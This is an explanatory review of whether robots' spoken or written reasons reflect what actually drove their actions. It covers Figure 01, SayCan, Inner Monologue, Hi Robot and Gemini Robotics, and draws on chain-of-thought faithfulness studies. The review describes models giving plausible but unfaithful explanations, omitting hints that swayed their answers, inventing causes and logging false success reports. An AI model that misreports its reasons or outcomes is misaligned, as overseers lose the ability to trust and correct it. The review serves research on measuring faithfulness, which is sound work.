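# Do Robots' Spoken Reasons Reflect What Actually Drove Their Actions?

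## What a robot claims when it gives a reason

A robot states a reason when it says aloud, or writes to a screen or log, why it did something or is about to do it. Many robots can now do this easily because they carry a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. The language model may plan the robot's work, talk to people nearby, or both, while other learned programs produce the movement.

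Researchers often treat stated reasons as evidence of a system's internal workings. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning (also called chain of thought), the text a model generates before it answers or acts. They estimated that about a quarter of the papers presented this text as a way to interpret the model. Of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did so. Whether the text can be used this way for a robot depends on how it is connected to the motors, which is hard to observe from outside.

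In a March 2024 film, for example, the robotics company Figure showed its humanoid robot, Figure 01, working with a model from OpenAI at a kitchen table. A man asks what the robot sees, and it lists a red apple on a plate, a drying rack with cups and a plate, and the man himself with his hand on the table. He asks for something to eat, and the robot hands him the apple. Next, he puts some rubbish in front of the robot and asks it to clear up and, as it works, to explain its choice of the apple. "I gave you the apple because it's the only, uh, edible item," it answers, and adds that it means the only one it could offer him from the table (MobileSyrup, 2024).

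Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that nobody controlled the robot remotely and that the video was uncut and ran at normal speed. VentureBeat quoted him and noted that this was a demonstration of a prototype. Live Science suspected a recording because the robot's "uh" and repeated "I" sounded so human (*AI-powered humanoid robot can serve you food, stack the dishes*). The system is now out of date, since Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025 and switched to its own models, according to The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025).

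The Decoder published an account of the design from Corey Lynch, an engineer at Figure, that is clear enough to show which part of the system produced the sentence. OpenAI's model, which accepted images as well as text, received the whole conversation so far, including past images. It generated the spoken replies and selected which learned behaviour the robot should run. Separate networks then turned camera images directly into movement, taking in images ten times a second and putting out wrist positions and finger angles two hundred times a second.

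Roboticists call a learned program of this last kind a policy: it turns what the robot senses, and sometimes text, into movements. A skill is a policy trained for one short job, such as picking up a sponge, which another component can call by name. The planner is the component that decides which step or skill comes next. In Figure 01, the OpenAI model was the planner and also produced what the robot said. The control pathway is the chain of computations that runs from the sensors to the motor command and determines what the robot does. For the apple, the planner received camera and microphone input and selected a hand-over behaviour, which then used fresh camera images to control the fingers. The robot spoke the "because" sentence on request, after the man already had his apple, so the sentence was not part of that pathway.

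Other designs merge the planner and the policy. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network, built from a model pretrained on images and text, that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Ordinary chat models do not yet replace the trained policy. Anthropic tested its models, up to Mythos Preview, on several robot bodies. None could control a humanoid without a pretrained policy, but on a good run a chat model with no robotics training could write the tools it needed to walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. A model may therefore fluently describe a grasp it could not perform.

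### Four questions about one sentence

A listener can check whether the robot's sentence about the apple is true of the scene and whether it matches the motion. The sentence was probably true, since the robot's own inventory of the table listed no other food. The robot also said it gave an apple, and it did, so the sentence matched the motion. Comparing a stated action or reason with the observed motion is an agreement test.

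*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves task performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selects the action. If an explanation is faithful, a change in the stated reason would have changed the action. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a listener, whether or not it is faithful. Figure 01's sentence was plausible. It cannot have been functional for the hand-over, because it came too late, and nothing in the film shows whether it was faithful.

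These questions can easily have different answers. In each of the following invented variants, the robot writes "the apple is the only food here" before it moves.

| Invented variant | True of the scene? | Matches the motion? | Helped the robot succeed? | Produced the motion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all training demonstrations ended with an apple, and the robot hands one over whatever it writes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
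| The apple is wax, and the planner calls the apple skill because of the sentence | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writing any sentence about the table improves the grasp, but changing "apple" to "cup" alters nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The sentence selects the apple skill, but the skill's policy closes the fingers on a cup | Yes | No | No | Yes, as far as the choice of skill |

People tend to forget that a false reason can be faithful, as in the wax apple case. That reason would help an engineer find the fault, which is that the robot mistook wax for food. The robot with the apple habit said something true, but its statement would send the same engineer looking in the wrong place.

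In the variant with the cup, the sentence explains why the robot chose the apple over the cup, but not the angle of each finger. A spoken reason nearly always explains a robot's behaviour at this coarse level, and it is fair to judge the reason at that level.

### The counterfactual criterion and the bypass

A little notation makes the criterion exact. Let o be the observation (the camera images and the instruction), z the words and a the action. For a robot that writes before it moves,

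p(a, z | o) = p(a | z, o) p(z | o).

The model produces words z from its observations o with probability p(z | o), then produces an action a from both with probability p(a | z, o). The probability of the words and action together is p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) p(a | z, o). This is the product rule of probability, so it holds for every model of this kind, including one whose words have no effect on its actions.

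In a made-up example, two robots face the same table, with an apple and a cup on it. Both write that the apple is the only food, and both hand over the apple in 95 runs out of 100, so their logs are indistinguishable. An experimenter then replaces the sentence with "the cup holds the only food" and leaves the camera image and the instruction unchanged. Robot A's probability of taking the apple falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so the sentence governed its choice, while robot B's probability stays at 0.95. A replacement test like this one changes the reasoning text, holds all other inputs fixed and measures the change in motion.

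Robot B is possible because the action network, written p(a | z, o), receives the picture and the instruction (o) as well as the words (z), and it may have learned in training to use only o. A bypass is a route from the sensors or the instruction to the action that does not pass through the words.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the same structure in text-only models, where a prompt P leads to a chain of thought C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning the information travels P → C → A, while a shortcut runs P → A directly. They ask three things of the chain:

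- Sufficiency: the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the chain is known, written H(A | C), is low.
- Completeness: given the chain, the prompt tells almost nothing more about the answer, written I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

Robot B's records could look excellent on sufficiency and completeness, since the sentence and the apple always appear together. The three researchers point out that necessity cannot be determined from transcripts, so testing it requires changing the words and seeing what the robot does.

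Removing the bypass would change p(a | z, o) to p(a | z). This is at least conceivable for a chatbot but close to hopeless for a robot hand, because "pick up the apple" contains no coordinates, and without the camera the hand will miss. A weaker, more practical requirement is that the robot choose among actions based on the words and use the camera for the geometry. Foutter and colleagues formally define a stricter standard, in which each stage of the reasoning depends only on the stage before it and the action depends only on the last stage.

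An experimenter can also leave the stated reasoning alone and change the situation it describes. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, proposes taking the factors that the reasoning called decisive, building a new input in which they differ, and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes and cites a fallen tree in its path. If the tree is edited out of the picture, the car should carry straight on. For the apple, one could swap in a wooden copy and set bread beside it. A robot that had acted because the apple was edible would reach for the bread.

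The two interventions test different things. Changing the world changes o, which may affect the words and the action by separate routes, so robot B could easily pass the bread test if its bypass responds to food. Passing would show that the fact cited in the sentence was a cause of the motion, but not whether the fact affected the motion through the sentence. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) describe a "double promise" in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. A driving model that writes that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, and that it will therefore slow down, implies both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of it. Figure 01's remark about the apple allows only the test on the world, because the sentence did not exist when the hand moved.

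### Before, beside or after the action

What a test can find depends on where the words come in relation to the action. They may come before the action and serve as input to it, as in a planner's text that names the next skill, or the written reasoning of a driving model called AutoVLA, which generates its movements as a continuation of its own text.

A robot may also produce words alongside its action without using them to choose the action. Manalu and colleagues had to leave one driving model, OmniDrive, out of their experiments because its path planner does not take the reasoning as input, so editing the text would be pointless. Another model, ORION, falls between the two arrangements. Its path planner takes as input an internal vector computed by the language model, not the emitted sentence, so the words can affect the path only through their effect on that vector.

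In other cases, as with the apple, the robot gives an after-the-fact explanation, which it generates once it has chosen or carried out the action.

Words that a robot produces alongside or after an action did not cause it, but they can still be informative if the computation that produced the action also shaped the words. This may have been true of Figure 01, because the same model selected the behaviour and answered the man's question, and it could draw on the earlier conversation and pictures. But anyone watching the film would have given the same reason without knowing how the robot worked inside, so the answer is weak evidence that the robot had access to what drove its action.

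A robot may state its reason before it acts, but that order does not make the reason a cause of the action. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the same point about text-only models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, noting that a model samples its reasoning before its answer. Most of the methods for testing robots originated in work on text-only models.

### What tests on text-only models have found

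Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning that a 175-billion-parameter language model wrote for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it, or replaced it with rows of dots. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions, having the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that the model benefits only from extra computing time. Paraphrases worked about as well as the original wording.

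Their figures also support treating functional and faithful as separate properties. On a test of logical reasoning, the written steps raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the steps more than in any other test except algebra. On a sentence-completion test, the steps lowered accuracy, but the answers still depended on them more than in several tests where the steps helped.

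Other studies plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged sample questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position in the next question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models justified their wrong answers without mentioning the ordering.

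Later experiments gave reasoning models an open hint ("the answer is C"). Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) gives a rate under 20%, citing *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). The rate varies widely between models. Jia, Benton and Easley found that, on questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%.

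Barez and colleagues concluded from results like these that written reasoning is not sufficient as an explanation without further checks. They require a justification to be sound, causally relevant and complete. They consider an assertion irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that the hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Any short account of a large computation leaves things out. They first reproduced the bad news, with at least 80% of cases counting as unfaithful on the three smaller models they tested. Then they measured how a hint travels, using two comparisons:

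- Direct effect: add the hint to the question but keep the reasoning written without it, and record the change in the probability of the hinted answer.
- Indirect effect: keep the question free of the hint but insert the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence, and record the same change.

For a robot, the experimenter measures the direct effect by pairing a new picture with the old sentence, and the indirect effect by pairing the old picture with a new sentence. When a hint was framed as a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed from zero for all of these models and question sets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was often about as large. When the hint was in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger.

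So the hint affected the answer partly through the stated reasoning and partly by bypassing it, in proportions that varied with the model and the kind of hint. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's narrow claim that failing to mention a hint does not prove the reasoning had no effect on the answer. It is less reassuring for someone who relies on the explanation to learn what mattered. When they sampled the reasoning up to 16 times per question, the chance that at least one version mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below half for the other two. This result, their other main one, has the same limit, because a robot asked about an apple answers only once. Barez and colleagues do not require a one-to-one record of the computation, so the disagreement is over which omissions matter. For a robot, leaving out a cause that would change its next action is a serious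 omission, even if the rest of the explanation is honest.

More recent work by Jia and Mu explains some of the variation. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. With the model Gemma-2-9B, the corruption led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of corruption mattered little. Altered numbers rarely caused errors in the easy arithmetic, but they did so 64.5% of the time in hard multistep arithmetic. The harder the task was for the model, the more it relied on its written reasoning. Handing over the only food on a table is presumably an easy task, so a robot's stated reasoning may have little effect on that action.

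Training also affects how much a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models of early 2026 by removing their reasoning steps one at a time. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by reward), the share was 74 to 88% on five of six tasks and 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. Visible deliberation did not guarantee a higher score, since Grok-4 scored lower on judging sentiment with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

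Careful reading does not make up for the missing experiment. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models many times from each point in their reasoning and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two reasoning steps raised the possibility of a mistake in nearly the same words. One left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models asked to identify the influential steps from the text beat a simple baseline but remained far from the best achievable score. A model trained for this task came close to that score when the final answer was wrong, but fell far short when it was right. If robots behave similarly, readers can tell least from the words of a log when the run was successful.

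## Planners that choose the next skill by scoring sentences

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a planner that chooses a robot's next action by scoring short sentences. The researchers, from Google and the robot maker Everyday Robots, tested it in an office kitchen on a one-armed mobile robot. SayCan is no longer current, but it is a good place to start because anyone can inspect the scores behind each choice.

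### How SayCan chooses

SayCan works from a fixed list of skills. Each skill has a text label, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge", and a function that estimates how likely the skill is to succeed if the robot starts it now. Ahn and colleagues call this estimate an affordance.

A language model can assign a probability to any text it is given. SayCan gives Google's PaLM every label on the list and obtains the probability of each one as the robot's next line in a dialogue with the user. Limiting the model to these labels keeps the plan within the robot's abilities. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) shows how freely generated replies can fall outside them. For the request "I spilled my drink, can you help?", GPT-3's reply suggested a vacuum cleaner, and the reply from another model, FLAN, was an apology for the spill.

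SayCan then repeats a short loop:

1. The language model scores each label, given the request and the steps chosen so far.
2. The affordance functions estimate each skill's chance of success in the current situation.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers for each skill and picks the highest product.
4. The robot runs that skill.
5. The program adds the skill's label to the dialogue and starts again, until the winning label is "done".

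Write i for the request, s for the current state, ℓ for a skill's label and c for the event that the skill succeeds. The rule is then

chosen skill = the skill with the largest p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i).

The product estimates the chance that running the skill will advance the request. It assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a successful one makes progress with the probability the language model gave its label. The second assumption is generous, because that probability also depends on wording. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelt label or a wrong "a" or "an" could cause problems, and that too many apples in the prompt's examples distorted the scores for apples. These factors can change a skill's score, but nobody would give them as reasons for choosing it.

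### A spilled drink, with invented numbers

Suppose the robot is standing at a counter when someone tells it about a spilled drink. A sponge is half hidden behind a bottle, and the empty can is in plain view. The numbers below are made up.

| Label | Language model's probability | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| pick up the coke can | 0.30 | 0.80 | **0.240** |
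| go to the trash can | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 |
| done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The language model scores the sponge twice as high as the can, but the robot picks up the can because its estimated chance of success there is eight times as high. Asked why, a language model with access only to the conversation might answer, "You spilled your drink, so I'm clearing away the can." That answer is plausible, and clearing away the can may well be useful, but it leaves out the deciding factor, that the sponge looked hard to grasp. A listener who knew this could move the bottle, and the robot would take the sponge once its estimated chance of success with it rose above 0.40.

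A program that read both columns could give a better explanation. It could report that the sponge would help more but the can was the safer grasp, which would faithfully explain the choice between them.

One of the paper's real runs, in which the robot was fetching two sodas, has the same structure. After it delivered the first, the affordance scores kept it from stopping too early. The researchers had fixed the score for stopping at 0.1, because stopping isn't a physical action whose chance of success can be estimated. "Because you asked for two" would have been a natural explanation for carrying on, but it would have left out the role of that fixed score.

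When the researchers removed the affordance scores and let the language model choose alone, the share of requests with a correct plan fell from 84% to 67%. On requests that tested whether the robot took account of its own situation, such as already holding the can, the share fell from 64% to 18%. So the affordance scores turned a wrong plan into a right one for at least about one request in six, and an explanation based on the language model alone would have left out their effect.

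### What the chosen sentence causes

In SayCan, the winning label determines which skill runs. For learned skills such as picking up an object, a single policy network handles many objects and receives the encoded label together with the camera image. The network does not receive the user's request, so the request can influence the arm only through the label, while the camera image can influence it directly. When the researchers instead fed the full request straight to the policy network, it completed none of the 101 test requests.

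The label explains the choice of a skill but not the skill's movements. The policy computes the movements from the image, and no part of SayCan puts that computation into words. The policy learned from 68,000 demonstrations by human operators and 12,000 successful runs of earlier policies.

The affordance score also provides little basis for a reason, because it is a single number with no explanation attached. For picking up objects, the researchers trained the arm's policy to imitate demonstrations, because this worked better, but took the success estimate from a second network trained by reinforcement learning. Strictly, then, the estimate predicts whether a different controller would succeed. The researchers then rescaled it so that a raw value of 0.2 or less counted as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain.

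SayCan scored other skills without a learned estimate. It scored navigation by distance and gave putting an object down a fixed value of 1.0, on the grounds that the language model already favored this skill only after the robot had picked something up. If the robot said "I checked that I could put the can down here," that would be false, because SayCan made no such check.

The label also cannot explain a failed grasp. SayCan adds "pick up the sponge" to the dialogue once the skill has run, even if the robot failed to grasp anything. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that the system could not easily react when a skill failed despite a high estimated chance of success. A successor, Inner Monologue, feeds outcomes back to the planner as text.

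### Explanations written before the plan

SayCan handled negation badly, such as in requests for a snack that is not an apple. To fix this, Ahn and colleagues tried a variant in which the language model first writes a line headed "Explanation". Asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that the user wanted such a drink and that it would bring the lime soda. The program then added this line to the prompt and scored the labels as before.

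The explanation, e, therefore affects the scoring by changing the language model's factor from p(ℓ | i) to p(ℓ | i, e). A sentence that names the lime soda probably makes "find a lime soda" a more likely next line. But e is not an input to the other factor, the success estimate p(c | s, ℓ), or to the arm's policy. The model also generates the explanation without using the success estimates, so the explanation cannot describe how they changed the choice.

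The request also stays in the prompt, so the planner can choose a skill without relying on the explanation. A Google Research demonstration happens to show this. A user asks the robot to throw away a spilled orange soda, bring something to clean up with, and then bring a replacement. The written interpretation is that there are three tasks and "I will do one and then the other." This names no object and miscounts the tasks, yet "find an orange soda" scores 1.00 and "find a sponge" 0.03, so the choice of soda must have come from the request.

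In the same demonstration, when a user asks only for something to clean up with, the system generates an interpretation that names the sponge, and the robot fetches it. This doesn't establish that the stated reason governed the action, because the request changed along with the interpretation and either could have changed the plan. A replacement test would keep the request, change "sponge" to "lime soda" in the interpretation, and score the labels again. Ahn and colleagues showed several successful runs with explanations but did not report such a test. Their examples suggest that the explanations are functional, since the system could now handle negation, but do not show how faithful the explanations are.

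### Correct plans and failed movements

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 requests and had three people judge each result. They counted a plan as correct if at least two judges agreed that the chosen skills could fulfil the request. They judged separately whether the robot had fulfilled it.

| Setting | Correct plan | Request fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the skills were trained | 84% | 74% |
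| Real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Added drawer tasks (21 trials) | 100% | 33% |

If the robot succeeded only when its plan was correct, it failed to carry out about one correct plan in eight in the mock kitchen and about one in four in the real one. In the real kitchen, it had the most trouble with requests that spelled out the steps, such as picking up a coke can and bringing it over. The plan was correct for 93% of these requests, but the robot fulfilled only 47%. It often failed to open drawers far enough or close them fully.

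A narrator that read the plan aloud would have been right about what the robot was trying to do in all of the drawer trials, but wrong about the outcome in two-thirds of them. Because the label selects the skill, it supports the sentence "I am going to put the coke in the drawer", but "I put the coke in the drawer" requires evidence from after the movement.

Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. An engineer who had only the language model's account of a bad plan would therefore look for the fault in the wrong component about a third of the time.

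### The case for a readable plan

Despite these gaps, SayCan explains its choice of skill better than most of the systems that followed. Ahn and colleagues described its output as a "fully explainable sequence of steps", and Ichter and Hausman argued that users can understand a decision by looking at the language and affordance scores separately. These claims are reasonable at the level of skills. The label is the selection itself, so it cannot be an explanation composed afterwards. The log also lists the rejected options and how close their scores were, which a written explanation usually omits. Readers can also work out by hand what would have changed the decision, as with the 0.40 threshold for the sponge, without running the robot again.

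The objection is that this explains the decision with two numbers but doesn't explain the numbers. This is a real limit, but a small one for a user who wants to know whether to rephrase the request or move the bottle. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still describes the high-level decisions of such systems as interpretable, but notes that they typically depend on skills defined elsewhere.

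### What replaced the scoring

That dependence is one reason researchers moved on from scoring. *ConceptBot* (2025) notes that a closed list makes choices simpler and safer but limits the robot in changing surroundings, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, still counts tasks that need a missing skill as unsupported. Another reason is that SayCan has to score every available label at every step, which takes far more calls to the language model than generating a plan, as *LLM-Planner* (2022) pointed out.

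Many planners now generate a free-form command and pass it to a vision-language-action model. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) finds that natural language is currently the favoured link between the two. Program code is precise but brittle, and pictures of the goal take a lot of computation to generate. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this arrangement in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026). On long simulated tasks, their best planner succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 25% for the action model alone.

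This design no longer scores feasibility separately. Instead, the prompt includes an instruction to consider what the action model can do, given the previous steps and the current scene. The researchers also had a model summarise ten earlier attempts at the same task into short notes on the action model's abilities, and adding these notes raised success on long tasks from 52% to 60%. People can read the notes, but no log shows how much they influenced a given command.

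The prompt also tells the planner to think step by step internally without outputting its thoughts, so a person who read only the commands would not see that thinking. Turning on this hidden thinking raised the smallest planner's success rate from 49% to 58% on long tasks, and from 59% to 75% on tasks with indirect instructions.

Free-form commands also control the motion less reliably than SayCan's labels. A label selects an entry from a list, whereas an action model has to interpret a new sentence and may respond to it poorly. When Hu and colleagues trained the action model π0.5 further on a single instruction, it became less responsive to others, and success with the same kind of planner fell from 73% to 32%. A command may therefore accurately record the planner's output without reliably indicating what the arm did.

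Some planners still use scores. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one in which the language model proposes a few candidate skills and a geometric planner estimates whether each is feasible. As in SayCan, the system multiplies the language model's score by the feasibility estimate and picks the skill with the highest result. When the planner in *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is unsure, it generates several candidate subtasks. A second model predicts a picture of each subtask's result, and a third rates how good that result would be. Another model then reads the best candidates, with their pictures and scores, and writes the final command, which may differ from all of them.

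In ten trials of each task, the search raised the number of successes from five to seven for making milk tea and from six to nine for sorting books. For unfamiliar arrangements of books, the planner chose the right next step 74% of the time, against 57.5% for a simpler version that took the top-scoring candidate. Part of that gain may come from looking several steps ahead, which the simpler version did not do. But the more accurate planner is also harder to explain, because the final model can choose a candidate other than the top-scoring one, and the scores don't show why.

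Actual trials can also replace the success estimate. In *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026), a language model picks a skill by comparing text descriptions, and the robot tries it several times. If most attempts fail, the model switches to the next candidate. A narrator for this robot could cite a record that the rejected skill was tried and did not work, which SayCan never had.

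Google's current planner again chooses from a menu of functions. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, from July 2026, shows the model directing Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, by calling its navigation and arm functions. The model outputs the name of a function and the values to use, and ordinary software runs it. Like a SayCan label, the call selects the action, but it comes without a list of rejected options and their scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* page adds that the model "can explain its thinking and actions". In a code example from Google's developer documentation, the program prints the model's summary of the job only after the last function call, so the summary is an after-the-fact explanation.

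## Planners that narrate the task as it runs

SayCan's record listed a skill even when it had failed. Inner Monologue, its 2022 successor, addresses this by writing reports of each outcome into the planner's prompt while the robot works. The reports come from a success detector, which judges whether the last skill worked, from a program that lists the objects in view, and from people who answer the robot's questions. The planner, a language model with no extra training for the job, reads these reports and writes the next step. Inner Monologue found that the robot completed its instructions significantly more often with this feedback.

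The prompt also becomes a running account of the task, so a robot that reads it aloud can report a failure and explain why it is trying again.

### A failed grasp, line by line

In this invented run, the robot misses the can on its first attempt.

| Line | Text added to the prompt | Component that wrote it | What it had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bring me the coke can. | User | |
| 2 | Objects in view: coke can, apple | Object detector | Camera image |
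| 3 | Pick up the coke can. | Planner | Lines 1–2 |
| 4 | The last action failed. | Success detector | Camera images of the attempt |
| 5 | The can is slippery. Should I try again? | Planner | Lines 1–4 |
| 6 | Yes, please. | User | The question |
| 7 | Pick up the coke can. | Planner | Lines 1–6 |
| 8 | The last action succeeded. | Success detector | Camera images of the attempt |
| 9 | Take the can to the user. | Planner | Lines 1–8 |

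The policy that moved the arm generated none of these lines. The planner had no camera and received only the word "failed" about the first grasp.

The detector's lines still affect what the robot does. If an experimenter changed "failed" to "succeeded" in line 4, a competent planner would send the robot to the user with an empty gripper. "I'm trying again because the first grasp failed" would therefore probably be a faithful reason for the second attempt. There is less reason to think the remark about the slippery can is faithful.

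### How the account goes wrong

A wrong verdict from the success detector does the most direct damage, because this planner has nothing to check it against. The worse the robot is at a skill, the more likely a report such as "I've picked it up" is to be false. Suppose the detector is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the skill worked. About 1% of success reports are then false for a skill that works 80% of the time, compared with about 17% for a skill that works 20% of the time.

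In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team measured errors of this kind in a newer system. The system's planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, sees the camera images itself, sends plain-language instructions to a separate vision-language-action model and decides when each step is finished. The team sorted the failures on long tasks by cause, then compared them with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose planner, when paired with the same action model.

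| Cause of failure | ER 1.5 as planner | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 9% | 25.5% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 4% | 6% |
| Action model could not complete the step | 9% | 13% |
| All failures | 22% | 44.5% |

With the better planner, nearly a fifth of the failures came from ending a step at the wrong time. Ending a step too early puts a false entry in the record, because the planner treats the step as done and moves on. The team also found that models often took so long to judge a scene that the scene had changed by the time they finished. Sometimes no single camera showed enough to make the judgment, as when the robot had to put a pack of biscuits on a shelf next to a blue bowl.

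An incomplete scene description leads to a different mistake. If the object detector misses a sponge, the planner may fetch a paper towel and say that there is no sponge. Like the remark about the wax apple, that explanation is false but faithful. An engineer could find the fault by comparing the scene description with the camera image, if the system saved both.

A skill can also do something other than what its label describes. An arm commanded to pick up a can may take the cup next to it, and a detector that checks only whether the gripper is holding something will report success. The lines in the prompt are then consistent with each other but wrong about which object the arm picked up.

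It is harder to catch a cause that the planner makes up, such as the slippery can in line 5. The can might have slipped, stood out of reach or had a sticky base, and the planner would have received the same word each time. Write c for the true cause, L for the text in the prompt and e for the planner's explanation. The cause can affect the explanation only through the text, c → L → e, so

I(c; e | L) = 0.

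The explanation adds nothing to what the prompt already shows about why the grasp failed. It may be a good guess, since cans do slip, and it can influence later steps because it stays in the prompt. If the planner's next command is for a firmer grip, "slippery" may be the real reason for that command even if it isn't why the first grasp failed. A planner with access to the camera images might detect the slip, but its explanation could still be a guess.

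### Commands to a separate action model

Many newer planners do have that access, and they write their next step as a command to a vision-language-action model. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at the robotics company Physical Intelligence and tested on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries.

The planner runs once a second, or as soon as the user speaks. It uses the request and the camera images to generate a command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", and it can add a remark to the user. A speech program plays the remark, and the software deletes it before passing the command to the action model, which controls the arm.

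The remark can influence that command only inside the planner. A language model generates text in order, so the remark may affect the command only if it comes first. A user who hears the remark cannot tell which came first.

The training data give a further reason for caution, because a model wrote the conversations in them to fit actions that had already been recorded. Shi and colleagues cut recordings of human-operated robots into skills, mostly one to three seconds long, and labelled them. They then gave another model the images and the label and had it generate what a user might have said beforehand and how the robot might have replied. In one example, the user is lactose intolerant and the robot answers, "Sure, I won't put cheese on it."

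A planner trained on such pairs learns which remarks sound plausible alongside a given action. It may also learn a real connection between the remark and the command, since it produces both from the same request and images when the robot runs. But the training would equally reward a remark that only sounds plausible.

An evaluator who did not know which system was running compared each command with the request and the scene. Hi Robot scored on average over 40% higher than GPT-4o in the same role. GPT-4o at one point produced the command "pick up bermuda triangle". The evaluation tested whether the commands were appropriate, but not whether the robot's spoken remarks reflected what drove its actions.

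In another comparison, which comes closer to a replacement test, Shi and colleagues replaced the planner with a human expert who typed the commands, and the action model carried them out almost flawlessly. This is good evidence that the commands control the arm on these tasks, although the comparison is between whole runs, not single commands.

In Gemini Robotics 1.5, both the planner and the action model write readable text. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can look up the weather and send the action model the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model can then write shorter steps, down to "move the gripper to the left", and add them to its own input before it moves.

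The Gemini Robotics Team says this text makes the robot significantly more interpretable, because people can inspect its planned actions and predict its next steps, and that this transparency improves trust and safety. The team describes the evidence for these benefits as qualitative. In its main example, a humanoid is packing a bag when a water bottle slips from its right hand and lands near its left. The action model's next line is to pick up the bottle with the left hand. The recovery matches the text, but one matching run is weak evidence that the text caused it.

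The team also switched the action model's written thinking on and off, and the robot made considerably more progress on multistep tasks with it on, so the text helps the robot do the task. To test whether the text is faithful, the team could leave the bottle where it landed, change "left hand" to "right hand" in the text, and record which arm moved.

The action model's text also omits the report of a successful grasp that Inner Monologue would have recorded. When the humanoid has grasped a ball, the text changes directly from picking it up to putting it in the bag. The team counts this as an advantage because it removes the need for a success detector. However, a reader now has to infer a wrong judgment about the grasp from the next step, because the text doesn't state the judgment separately.

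Google has kept the planner separate from the action model. It describes its current planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, as a high-level brain that chats with people and leaves movement to "any given" action model. Google DeepMind (2026) released the planner alongside its own action models, including one that controls a full humanoid down to the fingertips. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer action model, presented as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

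Swapping the action model is convenient, but it may change how the robot responds to a given command. Shi and colleagues described a related limitation of Hi Robot, whose planner has no direct information about how well the action model completes each command because they trained the two models separately.

### Plans written as code

Some planners write a program instead of a command. The computer runs the code as written, without a second model to interpret it, and changing a coordinate changes where the arm goes. A comment beside the coordinate, such as "keep clear of the glass", has no effect when the program runs. At most, it influenced the code the model generated after it.

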